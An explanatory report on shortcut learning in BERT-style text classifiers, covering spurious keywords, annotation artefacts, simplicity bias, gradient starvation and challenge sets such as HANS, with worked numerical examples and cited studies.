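# Shortcut learning in BERT-style language models and adversarial attention as a remedy

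## What a shortcut is, and how BERT-style models read a sentence

A sentiment classifier labels a piece of text, often a line from a review, as positive or negative. Since 2018 developers have often built such classifiers on BERT, a language model from Google, or on a closely related model. SST-2, a standard collection of labelled film-review sentences, includes the phrase "a smile on your face", whose correct label is positive. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding*, point out that a model can reach that label from the word "smile" alone. Relying on that word gives the right answer here but the wrong one for a line such as "the jokes never raise a smile".

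The rule "smile, therefore positive" is a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that works on text like the model's training text (the training distribution) but fails when a surface cue no longer goes with the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for a pattern found across machine learning. In one of its examples, an X-ray classifier for pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) describes the same thing in language models as reliance on superficial cues instead of the meaning the task requires.

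### Relevant and spurious keywords

A keyword is a single word that strongly affects a model's prediction, whether or not it is relevant to the task. "Smile" is relevant to sentiment, although it doesn't determine the sentiment by itself. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the example of "Spielberg", which correlates with positive reviews because many of the director's films have been reviewed well, but expresses no opinion. The name is a spurious feature, an input property that correlates with the label in the data but is irrelevant to the task.

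We can't tell which sort of keyword a word is from how strong its influence is. Wang and Culotta fitted a logistic regression to sentences from film reviews. This model is much simpler than BERT and gives each word one weight. "Spielberg" was among the strongly positive words, along with "masterpiece" and "enjoyable". Among the negative words, the name of the actor Steven Seagal had a larger weight than "failure".

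To separate the two sorts, Wang and Culotta asked whether a word would, all else being equal, help determine the label. They approximated this by searching the data for a sentence with a similar context but a different word in the same place. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" is positive, while its match with "rare" in place of "refreshing" is negative, which suggests that "refreshing" affects the label. A sentence praising something "under the direction of spielberg" matched another with "kevin" in place of "spielberg", and the label stayed positive. Human annotators found the distinction easy and agreed on 96% of words. A program that learned it from 200 to 300 hand-labelled words did less well, scoring between 0.66 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. People can usually recognise a spurious word from its meaning, but a statistical method has to infer this from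 patterns in the same labels that produced the misleading correlation.

Relevant keywords cause trouble as well. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, take the word "not" in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open another. They describe a feature by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature took another value, in an example that has both the feature and the label.
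- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in an example that has neither.

A film title such as "Titanic" has zero necessity and zero sufficiency for sentiment. The word "not" has high necessity for contradiction, because removing it often changes the answer, but low sufficiency, because many sentences with "not" don't contradict anything.

Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus sufficiency, which makes "not" spurious too. They concede that, taken strictly, this definition may make every feature in language spurious, because context can change the effect of almost any word. The field has never fully settled on a definition, and *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that researchers often invoke spurious correlations without defining them formally. On the narrower meaning given above, "Spielberg" is spurious while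 "not" and "smile" are relevant, and a relevant keyword contributes to a shortcut only when a model treats it as sufficient. A model should therefore ignore "Spielberg" but keep using "not" in combination with the words around it. When Joshi and colleagues removed a necessary feature of this kind from a model's internal representation, performance fell significantly. A remedy that weakens all keywords equally may therefore improve how a model handles names but worsen how it handles negation.

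### Testing in and out of distribution

Generalisation is a model's ability to get new examples right, and robustness is its ability to keep doing so when the inputs change. Measurements of both depend on where the test examples come from. Researchers usually collect one dataset and split it at random into training and test sets. Both sets then have the same joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y, so the test is in-distribution. An out-of-distribution test uses data in which some correlation has changed, and this change is called a distribution shift. In Wang and Culotta's example, if Spielberg makes a bad film, his name starts to appear in reviews with negative labels.

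Geirhos and colleagues use a toy experiment to show why an in-distribution test cannot expose a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the positions varied, so it had learned location rather than shape. At least three rules fit the original data, based on the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The people who set the task intended the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicated this.

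Researchers can obtain the changed correlation in text in several ways. Wang and Culotta selected test sentences in which a spurious word would lead to the wrong label, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg, and measured accuracy on those separately. Others insert the cue themselves, so there is no dispute about whether it is spurious. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) inserts chosen actors' names into film reviews from the IMDB website, and Joshi and colleagues attached two exclamation marks to a quarter of their inference examples, 90% of which carried the label "neutral". A tester can swap or delete irrelevant cues like these and check that the prediction doesn't change. That check does not work for "not", because the prediction should change. The tester has to alter the surrounding words instead, and a wrong answer may then be due mostly to the new words rather than the shortcut.

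In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) distinguish out-of-distribution generalisation from adversarial robustness, which is resistance to small input changes designed to fool the model. They argue that shortcuts damage both. But the two need different tests, and improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

### From a sentence to a label

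*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses the Transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts an extra classification token, CLS, at the front. It looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. It then adds one vector for the token's position and another that marks which of two sentences the token belongs to, since some tasks use a pair of sentences.

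These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base version (110 million parameters) and 24 in the large one (340 million). In each layer, self-attention mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. A residual connection around each of these steps adds the step's input to its output, so each step adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. After the first layer, the vector at "face" also holds information about other tokens, possibly including "smile". For classification, only the final vector at the CLS position goes to the output layer, which turns it into a probability for each label.

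The model learns its parameters in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training needs no labels. Devlin and colleagues used a corpus of books with 800 million words and the English Wikipedia with 2.5 billion. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to predict them from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They did not mask every chosen token because the mask token never appears in later use. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage really followed another. In fine-tuning, the pre-trained model receives a new output layer, and training on labelled examples of one task adjusts all the parameters, old and new. This stage takes little computation. Devlin and colleagues went through the data three times for each task in a standard benchmark suite,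 and all their results can be reproduced from the pre-trained model in at most an hour on a single specialised processor.

Two of BERT's successors appear later in this report. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture but trained it for longer on about ten times as much text, with larger batches, longer sequences and masks redrawn during training. It also dropped the task of predicting the next passage. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changed the attention step by giving each token separate vectors for content and position and computing the attention weights from both.

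### Self-attention and the attention mask

Vaswani and colleagues define the operation at the centre of each layer as

SA(Q, K, V) = Softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Let H be the matrix of vectors that enter the layer, with one row per token. Multiplying H by three learned matrices gives the queries Q, the keys K and the values V, again with one row per token. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The formula divides these scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key vector, because dot products tend to grow with d and very large scores leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from. The softmax replaces each scaled score z in a row with e to the power z and divides by the row's total, which makes the weights in the row positive and their sum 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives each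 token a weighted average of all the value vectors. Each layer runs several copies of this operation, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices.

One entry of the softmax matrix, the weight that one token gives another, is an attention link. To switch links off, add a matrix M before the softmax:

Softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

M is the attention mask, and each of its entries is either 0 or minus infinity. Adding 0 leaves a score unchanged, while adding minus infinity makes its exponential zero, so that link gets no weight. Because the weights in each row must still sum to 1, the weights of the remaining links increase. The table shows the calculation for the word "on" in "a smile on your face", with invented scores, rounded weights and the CLS token left out.

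| Token that "on" draws on | Score | Weight | Mask entry | Weight after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.17 |
| smile | 2 | 0.56 | −∞ | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.17 |
| your | 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.48 |
| face | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.17 |

Wu and colleagues report measured weights for the same phrase from BERT's first layer, and these show a similar pattern. After their method masks the link from "on" to "smile", much of the attention weight from "on" goes to "your". "Smile" is still in the sentence, and any other token whose link to it remains open can attend to it as before. An attention mask also differs from the mask token used in pre-training, which replaces a word in the input.

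### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and adversarial training

Cross-entropy is the usual loss, or measure of error, for a classifier. For one example it equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 at p = 0.9, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 2.30 at p = 0.1, so it is largest when the model is confidently wrong. Pre-training uses the same loss, with the original token as the label. The standard way to train is to minimise the average loss over the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, observe that text models trained this way often exploit spurious correlations, such as markers of dialect.

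KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q over the labels y, it is D[p, q] = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)), which is zero when the two agree and greater than zero otherwise. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on a plain sentence and 0.6 on an altered version. The divergence is then about 0.23. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.31, so the order matters. If p puts all its weight on the correct label, the formula reduces to cross-entropy. If p is instead the model's own prediction on the plain sentence, the divergence can be computed without a label and used as a consistency loss, which penalizes differences between the predictions on the plain and altered inputs.

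Adversarial training sets two optimisations against each other. In symbols, it looks for

min over θ of max over δ of D[y, p(y | x + δ, θ)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the input, y for the correct label and δ for a perturbation no larger than ε. The inner step finds the small change that does most damage to the prediction, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce that damage. In virtual adversarial training, which He and colleagues used for their largest model, the model's own prediction on the unperturbed input takes the place of y. With text, the perturbation usually goes into the word embeddings, because a word, unlike a vector, cannot change by a small amount. Adversarial Self-Attention, the method of Wu and colleagues, keeps the contest between the two steps but has the adversary choose an attention mask in place of δ.

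## Why trained models settle on spurious features

More than one rule can fit labelled text, as with the pictures of stars and moons, and a rule based on one word may fit almost as many training examples as a rule based on the whole sentence. Single words become predictive because of how people write and select examples. Training then favours those words, sometimes even when the rest of the sentence predicts the label better.

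### How single words come to predict labels

SNLI is a large dataset for natural language inference. To build it, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence, the premise, and asked them to write three more, called hypotheses: one that the premise entails, one that it contradicts and one that it leaves open. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that the workers' writing habits left patterns, known as annotation artefacts, that revealed the labels. For a contradiction, workers often used a negative word such as "nobody" or "no". For a neutral hypothesis, they often added a reason or purpose, and for an entailed one, they replaced a specific word like "dog" with a general one like "animal". Even "cat" indicated contradiction, probably because so many premises described dogs.

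To measure how well the artefacts predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The intended task is impossible without the premise, yet the classifier got 67% of SNLI right and about 53% of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35% on either. The instructions to workers may be partly responsible. The example in SNLI's guidelines used "animals" and "outdoors" in its entailed hypothesis, and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the dataset. Checking the labels would not uncover this problem, because each example can be correct even if the dataset as a whole is skewed.

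Workers also wrote some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. Word overlap therefore predicts entailment, though unlike a keyword, it depends on both sentences.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives a general account of how such correlations arise. It defines a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label by itself. With two labels, each has probability 0.5 given any one word. The paper's example is "amazing", which can appear in negated or sarcastic sentences as well as in praise, so a competent reader would not judge a review from that word alone.

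They then model biased collection as rejection. Suppose that sentences containing "amazing" are half positive and half negative, and that the person collecting them discards each negative one with probability r. For every positive sentence kept, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the share of positives among sentences with the word is

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

The formula gives 0.5 when r = 0, about 0.67 when r = 0.5, and 0.95 when r is about 0.95. Gardner and colleagues claim only that it approximates the outcome of many kinds of bias, including bias in what people happen to write about, not that people really work this way.

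The formula does not depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data in the same way leaves the correlation in place and makes smaller correlations statistically detectable. In their test, a word counts as an artefact if its share of one label exceeds 1/2 + z/(2√n), where n is the number of times the word occurs and z sets how strict the test is. At z = 3, the threshold is 0.65 for a word that occurs 100 times and 0.515 for one that occurs 10,000 times. More annotators would help where their habits differ, but not where they share a habit or have all read the same instructions.

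Fine-tuned models pick up these weaker correlations too. Gardner and colleagues gave ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, sentence pairs in which one sentence was a single word and the other was empty. When the word was among the 50 most strongly tied to a label in SNLI, the label's average probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher than when it was among the 50 least tied to it. For RoBERTa on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. The strongly tied words included "for", "to" and "near", which few people would suspect of being linked to a label. But one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently within a full sentence.

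Under the competency standard, every correlation of a single word with a label is spurious, including those of "amazing" and "smile". This standard is stricter than the definition used so far, which treats both words as relevant to sentiment. The argument about sampling holds under both definitions, since selective data collection can strengthen a relevant word's correlation as easily as it can create one for a director's name.

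### The bias towards simple features

A correlation in the data makes a shortcut available, but a model could still learn a rule that also gets the exceptions right. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether networks learn such a rule when features differ in complexity. It measured a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to use the feature fully. In its synthetic data, one input was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a boundary with a single piece separated them. Along each of the other inputs, the classes alternated in five or seven bands, so separating them took four or six pieces.

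To find out which inputs a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled an input's values across examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling all the banded inputs at once had no effect on the predictions, but shuffling the simple input reduced performance to guessing. One network used a single simple input and none of the 249 banded ones. When the simple input was removed, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough capacity and data to learn the harder features.

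In another experiment, the simple input could predict only 95% of labels, while each seven-band input could predict all of them. The networks still used only the simple input and scored about 95% on new data. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even when the test data match the training data.

Keywords are simple in roughly this sense. If each word is a separate input, a single linear boundary can express a rule such as "amazing, therefore positive". It cannot express the rule that "not" reverses both "good" and "bad", because the effect of each word depends on the other. The analogy is limited because Shah and colleagues used fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks rather than Transformers, and they only hypothesize that real spurious features are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such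 work relied on partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. They supply one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than BERT.

Shah and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the inputs. Fully connected networks became somewhat more robust by combining several simple features, but they still ignored the complex ones. Adversarial training can therefore improve robustness without making a model use complex features, though this result doesn't show whether an adversary acting on attention would do better.

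### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes only which feature a network learns first. One explanation for why training fails to add the others later is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed the idea for networks trained with cross-entropy. Once a network classifies an example correctly from one feature, that example contributes little to further parameter updates, including those that would help the network detect another feature.

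In an invented example, a model is trained on 1,000 reviews, half of them positive. A keyword agrees with the label in 950 of them. The meaning of the whole sentence gives the right label in all 1,000 but is harder to learn. With cross-entropy loss and two labels, the error signal from a review is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the model's output score, which equals 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The table compares an untrained model with one that has learned only the keyword.

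| Reviews | Probability of the correct label | Error signal per review | Total signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 950 where the keyword agrees | 0.95 | 0.05 | 47.5 |
| 50 where the keyword disagrees | 0.05 | 0.95 | 47.5 |

For the keyword, the last two rows cancel, so its influence stops growing. For the harder feature, they add up to 95, less than a fifth of the original 500. Each of the 950 easy reviews now contributes a tenth of what it did at first, so the model learns very little more from them about the rest of the sentence. Half of the remaining signal comes from 50 reviews, and most of it disappears if the model fits those another way, such as by memorising them. If the keyword then agrees with the label in only 5% of test reviews, a model that uses nothing else falls from 95% accuracy to 5%.

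Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, when a network learns two coupled features, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Features are coupled when learning one affects learning the other. The proof also relies on strong assumptions: there are only two labels, and the network is so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its parameters.

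Their best-known test uses coloured pictures of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training pictures but only 10% of test pictures. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. This result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because any method that minimised the training loss would have used colour. A quarter of the labels were noise, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, fewer than colour did in training.

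In the same experiment, adding a penalty on large output scores raised test accuracy to 68.4%. Further tests showed that the network still used colour, though with much less confidence, and was more robust because it had also learned the digits' shapes. Pezeshki and colleagues also note that starvation can be useful, because failing to learn weaker features can protect a network from overfitting when the dominant feature works equally well on the test data.

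### The argument about cross-entropy

In the worked example, the keyword rule leaves some loss that the harder feature could remove. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that more training need not make a model learn the harder feature and give up the shortcut, even when a stable feature determines the label completely. A stable feature is one whose relationship with the label stays the same in new data.

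They study a linear model whose input is x = [B·z, y, δ]. The label y is +1 or −1, and the second input simply copies it, which makes that input a perfect stable feature. The shortcut z equals y in most training examples and −y in the rest, the exceptions. B is a number greater than 1 that makes the shortcut's input larger, and δ consists of many random numbers unrelated to the label. The argument has four steps:

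1. For two labels, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the model's score multiplied by the correct label. This loss keeps falling as m grows and never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins. Earlier proofs show that a linear model then approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.
2. Small weights favour the shortcut. Because its input is B times larger, a weight of 1/B is enough for a margin of 1, whereas the stable feature needs a weight of 1.
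3. The shortcut misclassifies the exceptions, but the model can correct these by using the random inputs. It can choose weights that match the exceptions' own noise. The margins of the exceptions then grow in proportion to the number of inputs d, while those of the other examples shift by only about √d. In effect, the model memorises the exceptions.
4. The shortcut and the memorised noise together require smaller weights than any classifier that depends more on the stable feature, so the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut.

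The theorem holds with high probability if there is enough training data, exceptions make up less than 10% of it, there are enough random inputs for each exception, and B is large enough. The keyword example, with 5% exceptions, would meet the second condition. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, 300 inputs and B = 10, the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. The model classified all its training data correctly but scored below 40% on the test data, because the noise it had memorised did not help it classify new exceptions.

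It is uncertain how far this applies to BERT. The proof covers linear models, requires a feature that predicts every label, and assumes that the shortcut has a larger scale. Puli and colleagues chose that scale to match the observation that networks tend to learn shortcuts first, but they don't show that keywords have a comparable advantage inside a Transformer. They test the practical implication on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic". Four losses that discourage very large margins raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that the loss is the cause, because a method that gives more weight to likely exceptions also reached 69.9%.

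Puli and colleagues consider simplicity bias and gradient starvation incomplete explanations. Simplicity bias contrasts linear features with nonlinear ones, but both features in their simulation are linear. The simulation also violates an assumption in the proof of gradient starvation. However, the theorem of Shah and colleagues uses the hinge loss, which becomes zero once the margin is large enough, so a network can settle on the simplest feature even without cross-entropy.

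The two groups also appear to disagree about margins. Shah and colleagues say that a large-margin classifier would use all the features and that networks fail to find it, while Puli and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the search for large margins itself. Part of the conflict comes from the different data, since the simple feature always predicts the label in Shah and colleagues' main experiments. Pezeshki and colleagues add that a network can have a large margin in its internal representation but a small one in input space. Several mechanisms can probably each produce a shortcut, and which matters most in a given text classifier remains an open question.

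### Pre-trained Transformers and rare counterexamples

Observations of language models support parts of this theory. Du and colleagues report that reading-comprehension models learn shortcuts within the first few training iterations, and that this affects whether they later learn more robust features. Bihani and Rayz describe how training loss falls quickly when a model concentrates on the most frequent words, many of which are shortcut features.

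More recent work suggests that reliance on a shortcut can vary in degree. In *MiMu*, a study of shortcut learning in Transformers, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on pictures with predictive backgrounds, watermarks or both. Backgrounds hurt accuracy on altered test pictures more than watermarks did, and classifiers trained with both usually fell in between. If the networks had relied only on the strongest cue, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments, adding watermarks should have made little difference. The experiment used images, so it is only indirect evidence about keywords.

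Pre-training affects how much BERT relies on spurious features because fine-tuning starts from learned parameters instead of random ones. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why pre-trained models often perform better when a correlation changes, in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on MultiNLI, where high word overlap usually means entailment, and tested them on HANS, which includes pairs with high overlap but no entailment. BERT-base scored 62.5% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%, while a BERT without pre-training scored 49.9%, about the same as guessing.

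Tu and colleagues found that the improvement depended on a few examples in the fine-tuning data, so the variety of text in pre-training can't explain it alone. Of MultiNLI's 393,000 training examples, 727 completely contradict the overlap rule because the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. The researchers removed examples without entailment, starting with those that had the highest overlap. After they had removed 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models did no better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random had no such effect.

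These counterexamples correspond to the 50 disagreeing reviews in the worked example. BERT without pre-training had the same 727 examples, but they did not improve its performance on HANS. Similarly, the linear model of Puli and colleagues fitted its exceptions without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. The pre-trained models did learn something general from these examples. Tu and colleagues do not explain why these models don't simply overfit to so few examples. Pre-training may already have made grammatical structure easy to read from the token vectors, so a feature that was hard to learn from scratch has become fairly simple.

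BERT learns slowly from counterexamples. Its accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on the counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. A developer who stops training when in-distribution accuracy levels off may therefore stop as the model is beginning to learn the counterexamples. One training method may also look more robust than another only because its model was trained for longer.

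Pre-training helped much less on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Here the shortcut is to treat any two questions with the same words as paraphrases. The training set of 364,000 pairs from the website Quora contained 247 counterexamples. On PAWS, a test set in which reordering the words often changes the meaning, the base version of BERT scored 36.1%, lower than the 40.6% it scored without pre-training. The PAWS sentences averaged 20.7 words, against 9.2 in HANS, and had more complicated grammar. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples of each kind, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but on PAWS the models struggled to reach 90% with nearly 12,000 examples. The number of counterexamples a model needs thus depends on how hard the alternative to the shortcut is to learn.

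Training BERT on related datasets at the same time raised its score on PAWS to 45.9%. To see where the gain came from, Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, and the score fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%. The extra datasets had mostly helped BERT generalise from counterexamples already in the Quora data. In both tasks, the models' robustness depended heavily on a few hundred counterexamples. Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-training does not let a model extrapolate to patterns missing from its fine-tuning data.

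## What shortcuts cost in accuracy and robustness

An ordinary test set has so few counterexamples to a shortcut that a model can get nearly all of them wrong and lose very little accuracy. Two studies from 2019 therefore built tests in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer half the time. BERT did little better than guessing on both. These results describe only the models of that year, but researchers still use the methods and report scores on one of the two tests.

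### Two early tests of BERT

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS to test whether inference models rely on three word-matching rules. Under the lexical overlap rule, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. Under the subsequence rule, it entails any unbroken run of its words, and under the constituent rule, any complete grammatical unit within it.

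For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it described something unlikely. They then fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%. The table gives its accuracy on HANS.

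| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Accuracy where entailment is correct | Accuracy where it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

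A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS. BERT averaged about 55% over the six parts, and a model can score in the fifties while getting almost every non-entailment pair wrong. BERT's errors also varied by template. It got about half of the pairs right when the hypothesis came from a clause after a word such as "if", but none when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

People also find the HANS sentences harder than those in MultiNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% in an earlier study of MultiNLI, though three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes, unlike BERT's, don't fit the three rules.

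McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to the training data. Other tests had suggested that BERT can tell subjects from objects, but training on MultiNLI did little to make it use this ability. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. (Tu and colleagues counted 727 counterexamples, presumably because the two groups matched words differently.) In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could fit them with another shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise contains a negation.

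When the researchers added 30,000 pairs in the style of HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score did not fall. Some of this gain came from learning the templates. When they left some templates out of training, BERT handled several of these well but got every withheld pair with a passive premise wrong. On a separate set of comparison sentences, the extra training raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

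The second early test concerned a single keyword in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to a conclusion. The model has to pick the warrant that supports the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

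BERT-large reached 77% accuracy in its best run, three points below the average for untrained people. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found this suspicious because nobody had given the model the necessary knowledge about search engines or monopolies. In 64% of the examples, exactly one of the two warrants contained "not", and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. BERT given only the warrants still reached 71%.

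Adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao added these gains to the 71% and concluded that cues explain the whole 77%. This sum is weak evidence because each figure is the best of 20 runs. The median fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added.

Niven and Kao's balanced test is more convincing. The alternative warrant always supports the opposite claim, so they could negate each claim, swap the correct answer and keep both versions. Every word in the warrants then occurred equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%. According to the paper's text, BERT had trained on the original, unbalanced data, though a table caption describes the training data as balanced too. Training on the negated examples gave scores above chance, which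 they attributed to other cues linking claims with warrants. The test therefore shows that what BERT learned from 1,210 examples did not work without the cues, but not that BERT couldn't learn to judge arguments from better data.

Niven and Kao also found that BERT relied less on "not" than two simpler models did, because it had learned when other cues were more useful. A stronger model may therefore depend less on any one keyword but still depend on a combination of them.

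### How researchers measure reliance

A partial-input baseline is a model trained on only part of each example, such as the warrants alone or, as in Gururangan and colleagues' work, the hypotheses alone. That part should not be enough to determine the answer, so a score above chance reveals a cue in the data. But it doesn't show that a model given the full input uses that cue. A score at chance doesn't rule out cues such as word overlap, which a model can detect only when it has both sentences.

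HANS is a challenge set, a collection of examples on which a suspected shortcut gives a known wrong answer. It tests the trained model itself, and errors that match the shortcut's predictions are good evidence that the model relies on it. However, a model can also fail because the sentences are hard or unfamiliar, and it can do well on the counterexamples for a bad reason. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, although this is correct for only half. When the researchers added a representation of each sentence's meaning to the text, the models rejected entailment for about 87% of pairs. Accuracy on the non-entailed half alone would have suggested a large gain, but overall performance on HANS did not improve.

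A tester makes a counterfactual edit by changing the cue in an existing example, then compares the model's predictions before and after. Because each example serves as its own control, this method comes closest to measuring the cue's causal effect. However, it is hard to change only the cue. Removing a word may also alter the sentence's length, grammar or tone, and the model may be responding to those changes.

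Testers can also plant a keyword in the training data, as Joshi and colleagues did with exclamation marks. They then know exactly how strongly it correlates with the label and can compare how well different training methods resist it, although an artificial cue may be easier or harder to learn than a natural one. Testers who plant the keyword only in the test data can examine a finished model without having seen its training data. But the inserted words make the text stranger, so the fall in accuracy combines the effect of the cue with that of the odd wording. To separate the two effects, testers need a control with equally odd inserted words but no cue.

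### Checking cues automatically

All these methods need someone to suspect a cue in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search and then check each cue with counterfactual edits. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any input, such as a test of whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never". From 5,000 MultiNLI examples, it produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the removal of faulty and duplicate rules.
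2. A statistical test keeps rules that go with a particular label, provided that the association also holds in a separate part of the data. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-scoring rules.
3. A screening step looks at examples where the cue is present but the correct label is not the one it suggests. A classifier that relies on the cue should predict the suggested label more often there than it does when the cue is absent.
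4. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the rule returns false but the correct label stays the same, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the suggested label falls significantly, and by more than a set minimum, the cue counts as one that the classifier uses.

BERT-base used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa-base used six, with the same result in all three training runs. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. The largest drop came from editing sentence pairs so that they shared no more than two words. This edit requires paraphrasing much of a sentence, so the paraphrasing itself may explain some of the drop.

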